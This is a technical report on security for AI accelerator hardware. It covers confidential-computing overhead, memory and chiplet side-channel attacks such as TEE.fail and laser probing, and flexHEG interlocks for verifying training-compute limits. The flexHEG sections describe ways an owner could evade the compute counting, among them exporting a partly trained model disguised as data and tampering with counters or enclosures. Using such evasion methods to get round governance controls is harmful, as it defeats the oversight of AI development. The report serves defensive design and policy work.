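
| Work | Hardware | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | One B300 | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | One B300 | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.6-27B, overlapping off | One B300 | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
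| Qwen2.5-72B, improved software, 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers | One B200 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | Four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | Eight B200s | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 14 combinations of load and prompt length | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia |
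| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | Eight B200s | 13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, which is close to its best results, but the 14 throughput figures it published show an average loss of 3.9%. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once, so small differences in their results don't mean much. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main MiniMax test five times on each side of the comparison. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the performance loss looks small, but they also published the bad results.

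With confidential computing turned on, a well-configured server running a large model will probably lose a few per cent of its performance, but one using standard software without further configuration could lose a third. Workloads that keep moving data between processor and GPU slow down even more. When Yin and Wang made a server repeatedly reload saved conversation data from the processor's memory, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

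Newer hardware should remove some of this overhead. The TDISP standard lets a GPU exchange encrypted data directly with the VM's memory, without a bounce buffer. Blackwell GPUs can support it with a compatible processor and software, but Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia lists TDISP among Vera Rubin's features.

### Attacks on the processor's memory

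The host processor's memory is easier to reach than HBM because it sits in sockets on the server board. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on this memory. They spent less than $1,000 to build a device that fits between a DDR5 memory module and its socket and records the traffic.

Intel and AMD processors encrypt this memory for confidential VMs, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats. The researchers watched for repeats during cryptographic operations and recovered secret keys, including one that Intel processors use for attestation.

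An operator with that key can sign a report that a VM is protected when it isn't. The customer would also receive a valid report from the GPU, because the GPU is genuine. The customer would then send the model's decryption key to a VM that the operator can read. The operator doesn't need to break the GPU's own encryption or firewall to do this.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia therefore falls short of a goal stated by Nertney and Mandakolathur, that probes on PCIe and DDR memory should not leak data or code, because it depends on the processor makers to protect DDR memory. Until those companies change how they encrypt memory, a customer has to trust the operator to keep attackers, including any among its own staff, away from the server.

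## Side-channel leaks between chiplets in one package

Even if an interposer blocks every forbidden message, one chiplet can still sense another's activity. Whenever a transistor switches, it draws a short pulse of current, and the number of transistors that switch depends on the data. These pulses make the supply voltage dip, produce an electromagnetic field and warm the silicon. Chiplets in a package sit close together and usually share some power wiring, so part of each effect reaches the neighbouring dies. An effect that reveals secret data in this way is a side channel. Unlike leaks through network contention, these physical leaks don't require the attacker to send any requests.

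Encrypting the links doesn't solve the problem. An encryption engine has to compute with its key, and that computation produces the leak.

### A communication chiplet that senses its neighbour

*Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026) considers a package in which a communication chiplet, with an antenna or similar contactless interface, sits close to a chiplet that encrypts data. The attacker either supplied the communication chiplet or took over its firmware. Its antenna picks up a faint signal from the encrypting chiplet's activity, and an analogue-to-digital converter digitises it. The attacker also needs to know the encrypting chiplet's inputs and observe the same operation many times.

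The paper's abstract describes the test as experimental, but it was a simulation from start to finish.

1. The victim is a small circuit in a 130-nanometre process. It combines a known 8-bit input with a secret 8-bit key by XOR, then looks up the result in the S-box, a fixed table from the AES cipher that replaces each byte with another.
2. The researchers simulated the circuit's supply current for all 256 possible inputs.
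3. They fed these currents into a 3D electrical model of a supply line one millimetre long, with a metal probe on a second chiplet 20 micrometres away. The model calculated the current that would reach the second chiplet's receiver.
4. For each of the 256 possible keys, they predicted how many ones the S-box output would contain for each input. A statistical test then measured how well each set of predictions matched the signal.

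Suppose the key byte is 0x52. Input 0x00 gives an S-box output with no ones, and input 0x01 gives one with six, so the two signals should differ clearly. An attacker who guesses 0x00 for the key byte would expect outputs with four and five ones, and so almost no difference between the signals. Over all 256 inputs, the correct guess fits the measured signals best. The most common version of AES has a 16-byte key, and an attacker can search for it one byte at a time in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2^128 for the whole key at once.

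The key byte was recovered with both probes. The first, a metal plate 50 micrometres square, picked up roughly the rate of change of the current. The test didn't work well on this raw signal, but the correct key stood out once the samples were summed to approximate the original current. The second probe was a wire running alongside the supply line. Its signal needed no reconstruction, but the key stood out only at the end of the recording, when the S-box output switched.

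These results show that the signal can contain the key, but not that a real chiplet could extract it. Di Natale and colleagues say the signal is digitised but do not give the converter's resolution or a noise level. They also left out the decoupling capacitors that designers add to smooth such pulses, and advise caution about the strength of the leaked signal.

Noise determines how many recordings an attacker needs. Averaging N recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so ten times as much noise takes about 100 times as many recordings. In the simulation, the attack needed 256 recordings for one byte. Attackers on real programmable chips have needed tens of thousands to recover a full AES key.

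The simulated circuit is also very different from an AI accelerator, and the attack recovered one byte of a key rather than a model. Antennas inside accelerator packages are still mostly a research idea. An encryption engine is a more realistic target than the compute dies because its key is short and it repeats the same operation on every block of data.

### Measured leaks through the power supply

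On a reprogrammable chip (FPGA), an attacker can measure voltage with ordinary logic, without an antenna or a converter. The usual sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. It slows down when the supply voltage drops, so counting the flips over a fixed time shows how much power the rest of the chip is drawing.

*Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) reviews attacks in which such sensors recovered an AES key from another circuit on the same FPGA. According to the paper, the attack also works between two FPGAs on one board if they share a power supply.

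The best evidence for packages with several dies comes from *Reading Between the Dies*, by Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer. They tested five FPGAs, each with three dies on a silicon interposer. Four of the FPGAs were in Amazon's and Huawei's clouds. On one die, they switched thousands of ring oscillators on to send a 1 and off to send a 0. Sensors on another die received 4.6 million bits a second with over 97.6% accuracy. The channel still worked when the sender and receiver were two dies apart.

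At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take 56 microseconds, about the same as with the GETXspy coherence attack. But here the coherence checkers would have no message to block. A Trojan on a die that holds a key could send the key to a die with an outside connection, even if the interposer allowed no traffic between the two dies.

The sender in this experiment was designed to send a detectable signal. With 500 oscillators in each group, the receiver made almost no errors, but with 100 it read just over 75% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. An encryption engine that leaks by accident would produce a much weaker signal, so the experiment shows that two malicious dies can communicate, but not that one can extract a key from a neighbouring die that isn't cooperating.

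Power channels also extend beyond the package. Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer sent data from a GPU to an FPGA through a shared power supply unit.

Some processors report their own power use, so an attacker doesn't need to build a sensor. AMD acknowledges that researchers used the power meter on its EPYC server processors to extract AES key bytes from protected virtual machines. The attack runs in the operator's own software. AMD's SEV-SNP technology has a setting that restricts access to the meter, and accelerators used for confidential computing probably need a similar restriction on their power readings.

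### Heat in stacked dies

Heat carries much less information than voltage because silicon warms and cools slowly. *On Mitigation of Side-Channel Attacks in 3D ICs* (Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2017) cites a heat channel on an Intel server processor that carried up to 12.5 bits a second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take about 20 seconds, but sending the whole memory of an MI455X would take almost 9,000 years.

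Heat is easy to measure because chips already contain temperature sensors to prevent overheating, and it remains after a program has ended. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) describes a channel between two customers who rent the same FPGA one after the other. The first warms the chip and the second measures its temperature. Wiping the memory between customers wouldn't prevent this.

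A hostile program might also use heat to slow down a neighbouring program. *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures* (Elahi, Badawy and Elshamy, 2025) proposes an attack in which a program heavily accesses the memory banks around a victim's data until the victim's banks overheat and the memory's thermal protection delays access to them. The program uses only memory it is allowed to use, so an address policy wouldn't stop it. The paper gives equations for how heat spreads through the stack but no figures for the slowdown, so the threat remains speculative.

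### Reading the links with a laser

Someone with physical access to the package can read its signals without touching a wire. Infrared light passes through silicon, and a transistor reflects slightly different amounts of it depending on its voltage. Deric, Mitard and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*, used this effect on an FPGA with three 16-nanometre dies on an interposer. They removed the heatsink, prised off the metal lid with a chisel and aimed a laser microscope at the backs of the dies. They assume that an attacker could rent such a microscope from a failure-analysis lab.

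The links between chiplets were easier to read than circuits within a die. A transistor that drives a wire across the interposer must be large to supply enough current, so it is easier to find and gives a clearer signal. The researchers took a couple of hours to locate the right transistors on an unfamiliar chip, and could then recognise the same structures within minutes.

The reflected signal is too faint to read in one pass, so the researchers averaged up to 100 repetitions of the same data. An attacker would typically get these repetitions by resetting the chip repeatedly.

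The delay sensors proposed by Deric and Holcomb, which should detect a probe touching a wire, are a poor defence against a laser. At full power, the laser slowed the signal by only 0.792 picoseconds, about one-eighteenth of the sensor's 14-picosecond step. Averaging many measurements made the change visible, but ordinary temperature changes can look the same, and an attacker could turn down the laser's power.

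Deric and colleagues recommend that the sending die XOR its data with fresh random bits and send those bits to the receiving die on a separate wire. The link then carries different values after every reset, so an attacker can no longer recover the data by averaging recordings across resets. The researchers say the overhead is low but didn't measure it. Full link encryption should work equally well if the dies agree on new keys after each reset.

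A large accelerator would be harder to attack this way. Without its heatsink, the FPGA ran almost 40 °C hotter even when idle, and an accelerator produces far more heat. The laser also can't get through a die's metal wiring, so in a stacked package like the MI455X the upper dies would probably block it from reaching the lower ones.

Chipmakers don't necessarily promise protection against this kind of attack. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) describes an attack by which researchers could recover encrypted configuration data from older single-die FPGAs. AMD considers the attack outside those chips' threat model and advises customers to keep their systems closed and physically secure. For some buyers, that might mean a tamper-resistant enclosure.

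### Defences and their costs

**Masking** makes the circuit's activity independent of the secret. The circuit stores a secret value v as two parts, a fresh random number r and v XOR r. Each part alone looks random, so an attacker has to combine measurements of both. The circuit must store at least twice as much data, and the S-box needs much more logic to work on the parts separately.

The overhead of masking is acceptable for an encryption engine but not for the compute dies. To hide an input x while multiplying it by a weight matrix W, an accelerator could choose a random mask r, calculate W(x + r) and Wr, and subtract the second from the first. This doubles the multiplications and still doesn't hide the weights.

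Noise from other chips only partly hides side-channel leakage. For *Side-Channel Leakage Evaluation of Multi-Chip Cryptographic Modules*, Monta, Miki and colleagues built packages with four encryption chips, stacked or side by side, and measured them with an external electromagnetic probe. In their statistical test, a score above 4.5 means that the signal depends on the secret data, but not necessarily that an attacker could extract a key.

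Running a second chip reduced the leak measured at the circuit board's power terminals, but running a third and fourth made little further difference. The other chips' activity didn't hide the leak at all when the probe was directly above the side-by-side chips. Monta and colleagues explain that the fields and power networks of side-by-side chips mix only weakly. This makes noise from other chips a poor defence, but it also suggests that a neighbouring chiplet would receive a weak signal.

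Designers can also add noise by generating dummy activity that hides the real pattern of heat in a stack, as Gu, Stow and colleagues (2016) propose in *Thermal-aware 3D Design for Side-channel Information Leakage*. In their analysis, this reduced a standard leakage score, based on the correlation between real activity and what the attacker observes, to below 0.05. Knechtel and Sinanoglu object that dummy activity uses power and adds heat, and that the best results require the most of it. An accelerator already limited by cooling would have to run somewhat slower.

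**Shielding and better power wiring** are the countermeasures best supported by measurements. In Monta (2024), *Chip-Package System Level Countermeasure Methodologies against Side-Channel Leakage Problems*, thick copper power wiring buried in the back of each chip acts as a capacitor that smooths the supply. In a stack of four chips, this wiring reduced voltage fluctuations by 59%. Detecting a leak at the board's power terminals took 14 times as many recordings as with a single ordinary chip. The copper takes up no space among the transistors but requires extra manufacturing steps.

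The probe's location made a big difference. Directly above a single chip, the buried copper made the leak worse because the supply current flowed through metal close to the probe. A chiplet stacked on top would be in a similar position to the probe. An aluminium sheet held at a steady voltage worked better, and Monta found no significant leak through it in 20,000 recordings. A similar layer between stacked dies might block electromagnetic leaks, but it would need openings for the connections between them, and the experiment didn't test such a layer.

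**Separate power regulation** should weaken leaks through shared wiring but doesn't eliminate them. Monta's chips had their own voltage regulators, and the leak still reached the circuit board. Park and colleagues got a lower voltage drop by putting regulators in the interposer, which shows that the supply was steadier but doesn't show that the leak was smaller.

**Placement** adds little overhead if designers consider it early. They can keep an encryption engine away from an antenna or an untrusted die, although the FPGA experiments show that a determined sender can communicate across two die boundaries. To reduce thermal leakage, Knechtel and Sinanoglu wrote software that arranges the circuits in a two-die stack so that temperature reveals less about activity. In simulation, it reduced the correlation between power and temperature on the lower die by 7.71% on average. Power rose by 5.38%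 and the critical delay by 10.33%. The correlation rose slightly on the upper die, so the method looks like a poor choice for a package with its compute dies on top.

### Using the same effects to detect tampering

ChipletQuake uses this coupling defensively, to look for Trojans through the shared power wiring. It can find a dormant Trojan because even an inactive circuit adds capacitance, which changes the power network's impedance (how strongly it opposes alternating current at each frequency). Sensors that only monitor a neighbour's power use would miss the Trojan until it switched on.

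Monfared and colleagues put 32 sensing blocks on the trusted die. For each check, the verifier picks a random set of blocks and frequencies, so an attacker can't replay an old response. The verifier therefore needs a separate clean reference for every combination it might use. In one test, the system distinguished two layouts of the same circuit when that circuit was two dies away. The blocks can use an FPGA's ordinary logic, but an accelerator's designer would have to build them into a die before manufacture.

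Knechtel and colleagues suggest putting sensors against physical attacks in a trusted interposer, which would help when the chiplets have few protections of their own. But whoever controls such sensors can also use them to spy on the chiplets. ChipletQuake's readings of a neighbouring die differed depending on whether it contained an encryption circuit, a signal-processing circuit or a small neural network. ChipletQuake warns that measuring a neighbour while it is running could enable side-channel attacks. The integrator therefore has to protect the raw readings as carefully as a debug port.

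## The flexHEG interlock: a separate processor on the accelerator's data path

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would let outsiders check what an accelerator's owner does with it, whereas the designs so far protect the owner or its customers. For example, two countries might agree to limit the amount of computation either uses to train a model. Each would want proof that the other complies, but neither would want to show inspectors its models or code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a device to each accelerator that checks compliance locally and reports only the result. It is the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder.

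One of the device's two parts is the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer beside the accelerator. It records what the accelerator does, checks the record against a set of rules and signs a certificate stating the result. Its design could build on Caliptra or OpenTitan and would be open source so that every party could inspect it. The owner may use the processor just to prove claims, or it can also enforce rules by blocking work that would break them.

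The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the accelerator and the guarantee processor. It can detect drilling with, for example, a fine conducting mesh in its walls, whose electrical resistance changes when someone drills through. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces for an inspector to find. A tamper-responsive one erases the secret keys at once and can also destroy the accelerator, perhaps by discharging capacitors into it. This response would work independently of the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

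### What the interlock can read and hold back

The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), puts a component called an interlock on the only path into and out of the accelerator. Training data, instructions from the host processor and results from other accelerators pass through the interlock. The guarantee processor can read them there, and might also read the accelerator's memory directly.

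The guarantee processor can hold back instructions or outgoing data, and can control which accelerators work together. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a key, encrypts it separately for every approved recipient, and uses it to encrypt everything its accelerator sends. A device that isn't on the list can't decrypt this data. Each sender uses one key for all its recipients because AI jobs often send the same data to many devices. The drawback is that an attacker who breaks into one device can read, and perhaps forge, messages from every device that sends to it.

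The interlock handles each of the accelerator's messages itself, so none can be hidden from it. Like the NYU interposer monitors, it doesn't depend on accurate reports from the chip it monitors. Engineers can therefore adapt the interlock to another maker's chip without seeing that chip's design.

This argument works for communication but only partly for computation, because the interlock can't observe the multiplications. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of them. They would like the processor to be as fast as one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, or about 0.5% of the whole GPU's speed. But it would have to fetch the inputs and results from the accelerator's memory through other components, and a skilled attacker might fake the data it reads.

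### Firmware and less integrated options

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add guarantees to an accelerator:

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host processor, inside a trusted execution environment | Quickest to try | Can prove what ran, but can't stop the owner from running something else |
| New firmware for controllers already on the accelerator | No new hardware | Needs the chip maker's signature, and outsiders can't easily audit a proprietary chip |
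| A retrofitted part, such as a new network card | Works with existing accelerators | Easier to disconnect |
| Hardware built into the accelerator | Best access to data and hardest to remove | Takes years and can't protect existing chips |

Firmware can enforce a simple limit without an interlock. For example, the accelerator could stop working unless it regularly receives a signed licence, which a regulator could issue only to owners whose records pass an audit. An attacker with physical access might get around this by briefly disturbing the supply voltage just as the boot code checks a signature, which can cause an unprotected chip to accept altered firmware.

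Petrie and Aarne prefer to start with the network card, which carries traffic between servers. Some cards already encrypt 800 gigabits a second, and Amazon fits its own cards in Nvidia systems. But the 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's racks exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. Instructions from the host processor bypass it too, so the card is an incomplete interlock for a single GPU. It makes more sense if the enclosure surrounds the whole rack and the rules treat the rack as one device.

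### Counting a training run across many devices

A rule might limit the training of any model to 10^26 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of interlocks could count these operations.

1. Every accelerator restarts, which clears its memory. Each interlock creates a new session number and sets its counter to zero.
2. The interlock counts its own accelerator's operations.
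3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches a list of every device that contributed to the data, with each device's count.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new devices to its own list. If a device is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.
5. If the next operation would take the sum over the limit, the guarantee processor blocks it.

For example, a job might have a limit of 4,000 operations. Accelerator A performs 2,000 and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each device kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000, so the guarantee processor would stop a job that was still within the limit. With separate entries, A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000, and A can perform another 1,000 operations.

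Each entry is about 28 bytes, so the list for a million devices is about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. But sending the list through an 800-gigabit network card would take 0.28 milliseconds, which would be a heavy burden if it were sent with every short message. They suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for a group.

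### How the count could go wrong

The biggest gap is in step 2, where Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can count the local operations. They suggest using the accelerator's performance counters, examining the programs it runs or estimating from its power use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers existing counters the weakest option against a determined cheat, because chipmakers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. A cruder method is to multiply running time by the chip's top speed. At an H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, a day counts as 1.7 × 10^20 operations. This would overcount whenever the chip waited for data, but the owner couldn't lower the count by tampering with the counters.

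A developer could also train up to the limit, export the partly trained model and load it, disguised as training data, into a new job. To prevent this, auditors could check where imported data came from, or the interlock could refuse data until it was several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations in steps of 10^26 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But the first run needs no restart, so the nine remaining delays add up to 27 months, plus the training time, which is still a serious obstacle.

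Some work is not counted. If an accelerator generates practice problems for a model and throws most of them away, the work on the discarded ones is not recorded in another device's list. A developer could also train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues suggest lower limits and reporting requirements to make this less useful.

The method can also overcount. One short message from a device that worked on a huge job would pass that job's entire count to the recipient, so operators would have to keep unrelated jobs strictly apart.

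### Development time, cost and speed

For hardware built into accelerators, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for design and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones at the frontier, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034, well after the 2027 target in the same report. Firmware or retrofitted parts might take two to four years if they prove easy to integrate.

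They put the cost of a major outside development effort at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to between 42 and 92 person-years, and sophisticated rules would take more. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that is $13 million to $28 million, so the upper part of the $10 million to $100 million range leaves room for making chips and paying experts to attack them. They also guess that owners would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% to satisfy regulations, but nobody has yet shown that a finished device would cost so little.

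The interlock's effect on speed depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate the share of an H100's computing power needed to encrypt each kind of traffic, assuming 75 operations per byte. The last column is based on the UCIe section's AES engine, which handles 128 gigabits a second.

| Traffic | Rate | Estimated share of computing power | AES engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 8 |
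| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% | 57 |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11% | 188 |

The percentages are correct for these rates, although the printed sum for PCIe repeats the HBM figure by mistake. They are a rough guide to the size of dedicated encryption circuits. The GPU would need a larger share of its compute than this to do the encryption itself, because it reaches its top speed only when multiplying matrices, which doesn't help with AES.

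A full record of the computation could be a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs ten programs a second and that each program takes a kilobyte to describe, so 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of records a second. Ten programs a second looks far too low for a chatbot. Asad and Grunseid's figures for a small language model imply about 32,000 GPU operations a second, which at a kilobyte each would produce about 3 terabytes a second across the cluster. The operations are repetitive, so the records should compress well, but the guarantee processor would still have to keep up with them.

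In April 2026, Ansari classed flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, and called the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor an open question. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, but it is much simpler than an interlock. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a related American project, led by Northrop Grumman, that pairs a separate security device with Nvidia GPUs. The device checks whether its surroundings are safe before the GPU may process sensitive data. It protects the owner's secrets but doesn't check whether the owner complies with an agreement.

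### When the attacker is a state that owns the hardware

Petrie and Aarne accept that a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today, but they reply that it would have to break into many of them. Stealing a model may take only one compromised device, but secretly exceeding a training limit could take thousands. Suppose a state has tampered with 1% of its accelerators and inspectors examine 300 at random. The chance that they miss every altered device is 0.99^300, or about 5%, provided they can recognise tampering.

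This is a good answer if the state wants to cheat secretly. A state that openly abandons the agreement doesn't care about inspectors, so only a tamper-responsive enclosure could stop it. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering, similar to what nuclear inspectors rely on, is a more suitable standard than an unbreakable device.

Heat and repairs make a strong enclosure harder to build. A Blackwell GPU can give off 1,200 watts, and air or coolant has to carry that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Larger enclosures are easier to design, but they hold more parts, so failures inside them are more frequent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained a model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an enclosure around a single GPU would have an interruption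 every six years or almost that, and an enclosure around a 72-GPU rack would have one every month. Many interruptions wouldn't require a repair, and spare GPUs in the rack could replace some of those that failed.

The rival states also have to trust whoever made the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two processors, each from a different bloc, and locking the accelerator if their outputs differ. In their example, this raises overhead from 5% to 10%. But either bloc could shut down the other's accelerators by making its own processor give wrong outputs. Three processors with a majority vote would avoid this, if the parties could agree on who should make the third.

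### Who controls the limit

To keep rules up to date, a guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it receives a new licence every few months. Whoever issues the licences could then disable the accelerator remotely by withholding one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a system, if worldwide, could invite serious abuse, and propose requiring several states to approve each change.

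If four of five states must sign each decision, no small group can impose a new rule, but any two can block a licence and stop everyone's accelerators. Requiring only two signatures makes it harder to block a licence but easier to impose a rule. Petrie and Aarne's design allows different thresholds for different decisions, so licence renewals could need fewer signatures than new rules.

Another safeguard is to give owners a minimum set of rights that nobody can revoke, such as the right to run small clusters. But if this guarantee had a security hole, nobody could force owners to fix it.

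The simplest protection is to leave out enforcement. The guarantee processor would then only help owners prove what they had done, and no foreign government could use it to switch off their chips. That seems the better choice for a first deal between rivals, even though it can't stop a state willing to be caught breaking the agreement.

David Dalrymple, who originated flexHEG, first planned a more ambitious device that would enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone. Some of those rules would limit what future rules could require. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) calls for security hardware that keeps its owner's trust and offers no channel for covert surveillance. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably couldn't enforce rules without reporting to anyone. A chip can't distinguish users who want to repair software flaws from those who want to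 exploit them, and inspectors need to know where the devices are.

### Chips already sold

Retrofitted network cards could bring some existing accelerators into the system, and the rest would matter less over time. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and every new chip had flexHEG, the older chips would make up about 8% of total computing power after three years. But they could still train anything they can train today, so states would have to register them and watch for secret stockpiles. A country with its own chip factories could also go back to making accelerators without flexHEG.

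Cankaya and colleagues propose a method that works with existing chips and doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Equipment on a data centre's outside connections would record hashes of the traffic, and the operator would later have to show which declared work produced that traffic. Optical splitters would let each side check the other's equipment. Nobody has built the system yet. It is meant to catch the results of secret work as they leave the building, so it wouldn't stop the work.

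### Moving the guarantee processor into the package

Petrie and Aarne list a chiplet beside the accelerator die as one possible place for the interlock. In a package like AMD's MI455X, the two I/O dies look like the best position, because all traffic leaving the package passes through them, including messages that bypass the network card. However, the I/O dies don't sit between the compute dies and the memory. An interlock in that position would have to handle up to 24 terabytes a second from twelve HBM4 stacks, eight times the H100's memory rate, and encrypting all of that traffic would take 1,500 AES engines.

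An attacker can unplug a network card but would need specialised tools to cut a chiplet out of a working package. The package would still need tamper sensors, since Deric and colleagues removed a package's lid and used a laser to read signals between the dies.

A separate die is also easier to audit than a block in the compute die. A factory that both sides accept could make it from a public design, and inspectors could open randomly chosen packages to compare the die with that design. But someone could divert compute dies before assembly and package them with ordinary I/O dies. If the guarantee processor were part of the compute die, every copy would contain it. The designer could keep the processor separate and design the compute die not to start without it, but the other side would then have to trust the circuit in the compute die that checks for it.

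Moving the interlock into the package also rules out retrofitting it and puts it on the slower schedule of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Petrie and Aarne recommend first developing the guarantee processor for a network card, in a form that chip makers could later reuse as a chiplet. Engineers could then find its flaws while they can still replace the card.

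## The chiplet protection profile and the verification of a whole package

Buyers of a chiplet package must decide which defences to require, then check whether the package has them. Buyers of chips for bank cards and passports often start from a protection profile, a published list of security requirements for one type of product. Engineers have now drafted a protection profile for chiplet systems.

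### How a protection profile works

Protection profiles are part of the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of products. A profile describes a type of product and the threats it faces. Its functional requirements cover what the product must do, such as refuse unsigned firmware. Its assurance requirements cover how carefully the developer must document and test the product, and how hard an independent laboratory must try to break it.

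A company that wants a certificate writes a security target, which explains how its product meets the profile. A licensed laboratory tests the product against the security target. A certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The profile also needs evaluation, because a product can meet every requirement of a bad profile and still be insecure. Eurosmart (2023), a digital-security industry association, gives the example of a profile for security blocks inside larger chips. Developers, laboratories and certification bodies worked on it, with T-Systems as editor. The testing company SGS evaluated it, and BSI approved the evaluation.

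iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) describes a scale of assurance levels from EAL1 (functionally tested) to EAL7 (formally verified and tested). A higher level means a more rigorous evaluation, not more security features. BSI's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages, Version 2.0* (2026), which covers single security chips, requires EAL4 with three additions. The developer must have stronger security at its sites and a procedure for handling reported flaws, and the laboratory must attack the chip with the skill and equipment of a very capable attacker.

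A profile also has to define the boundary of the product. The profile from DSC iTC, a group that writes requirements for dedicated security components, covers blocks embedded in a larger system. The boundary matters even more for chiplets, because a profile that covered every die but left out the interposer would miss the wiring between the dies.

### The draft for chiplet systems

ICCC's *A Protection Profile for Chiplet Systems* (2026) summarises a talk scheduled for September 29 at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome. It divides the threats into supply-chain threats, such as a chiplet that arrives with corrupted firmware and causes trouble once the package is running, and physical attacks between chiplets. The drafters consider the physical attacks more serious when an interposer connects the chiplets, and they note that some interposers are active. The NYU team, by contrast,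 put its defences in an active interposer, but required it to come from a trusted factory.

The profile is organised around five "missions" that a chiplet system must carry out: provisioning (installing the first keys, identities and firmware), ownership transfer (passing control of the hardware from one company to the next), debug, secure boot and remote attestation.

The drafters chose these missions because most of the feedback asked them to justify their requirements. For each mission, they identify the assets involved and who might attack them, then derive a requirement. For debugging, the asset might be a customer's key in a returned package, the attacker might be a repair technician, and the requirement might be to erase the key before debugging starts.

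None of the five missions covers checking memory requests while the package runs. Unless the detailed requirements add such checks, a package could carry out all five and still let a malicious compute die read everything in shared memory. Hostile software from another cloud customer doesn't clearly belong to either threat group.

The conference summary includes neither the detailed requirements nor an assurance level. Slides from the chip-design company Cadence (2025) have a similar starting point. They list two assets. The first is the chiplet's integrity and authenticity. The second is the "continuity" of its security assurance, which presumably means that a certified chiplet should keep its guarantees once it is inside a package. The threats are a rogue chiplet that interferes with the package and a genuine chiplet with altered firmware.

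Secure-IC, a Cadence company, offers a "Chiplets System-in-Package Protection Profile" for download, presumably the same document. Neither Secure-IC's page nor the conference summary mentions a certificate, so buyers should treat the profile as a draft. Given the physical threats, an EAL4-based level like the one for single security chips would be a natural choice, but that is a guess. Secure-IC also sells a root of trust for chiplets, so it benefits if buyers start to require one.

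Besides certifying each chiplet separately, someone has to check its assumptions against what the rest of the package guarantees. Suppose a laboratory certifies a memory chiplet on the assumption that every request carries its true sender's label. If a neighbouring chiplet can forge labels, that assumption is false even though the certificate is still valid. ICCC's *Secure Packaging of Chiplets* (2026), the summary of a companion talk by a member of a Japanese industry consortium, argues that evaluations must also cover the companies that assemble and test packages.

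### Who checks what, from design to resale

No single company can check a whole package at every stage. This is one sensible division of the work:

| Stage | Who checks | What they check | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Chiplet suppliers and the integrator | The circuits enforce the access rules | Approved designs and firmware measurements |
| Assembly | Assembly company and integrator | The dies work, are genuine and connect correctly | A list of each die's identity and position |
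| First boot | Integrator, then the first owner | Firmware signatures, settings and closed debug ports | Owner's keys and a certificate for the package |
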